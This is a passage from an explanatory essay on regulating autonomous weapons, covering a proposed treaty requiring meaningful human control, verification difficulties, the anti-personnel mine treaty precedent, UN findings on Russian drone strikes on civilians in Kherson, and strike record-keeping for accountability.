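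One of the clearer proposals, from Human Rights Watch (2022), is a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, ban those that target people, and regulate the rest. Such a treaty could probably allow the Harpy, because it targets radars, but with limits on where and for how long it searches. It would ban a drone that searches for soldiers by itself. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, so whether it was allowed would depend on how the treaty defined meaningful human control, which could itself take years to negotiate.

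Opponents of a treaty say the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that a broad ban could rule out software that reduces mistakes. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but a munition that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. A state that obeyed the treaty might then face an enemy that was secretly violating it.

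Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, but this is true of much of the law of war. States can't inspect each other's targeting decisions today, yet they still find rules against attacking hospitals useful. A treaty could also affect companies and customers before any battle, because manufacturers would find it harder to advertise and export weapons with a prohibited function.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, which requires consensus, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That would be quicker and would probably produce stronger rules, but the biggest producers might stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. Five European states near Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have recently left it because they want the option of defending themselves with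 mines. An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure once its members felt threatened.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about purchases. GAO's audits exposed the Orca's delays, and the Bundestag capped Germany's munitions contracts. But these checks cover cost, quantity and schedule, not how many munitions later hit the wrong target.

Investigations of strikes can fill some of this gap. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported on Russian attacks with short-range drones along the Dnipro in Kherson province. It found that the drones had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds more since July 2024, over an area stretching more than 100 kilometres. Investigators interviewed 91 residents and examined more than 300 publicly available videos and over 600 Telegram posts. They concluded that Russian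 forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder.

The commission could not visit Russian units, and Russia, which denies targeting civilians, does not cooperate with it. Russian units and their supporters chose which videos to post, so the videos aren't a random sample. Even so, the footage was strong evidence of intent, because operators could see that they were following people on bicycles and in cars, and some dropped explosives anyway.

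If software selected the targets, intent would be much harder to prove, because footage alone would no longer show it. Investigators would also need the weapon's settings and data, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

Better records would help answer some of the questions about the delivery van, including whether the operator had marked the right vehicle. Even after the munition has exploded, its control station can keep the last video, the target the operator marked, the software version and the time the link failed. These records would not show what the software did after the link failed unless the munition could send a short final message through the jamming or a second drone was watching. When armed forces buy the weapon, they could require the station to save these records, which would be much cheaper than adding the function later.

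Governments keep the details secret for good reason, since an enemy could use them to fool the software. But they can let independent investigators with security clearances see the records and then publish the findings. Australia did something similar in 2020, when its military inspector-general published a heavily redacted report on special forces in Afghanistan. Readers still learned that he had found credible information about the unlawful killing of 39 people.
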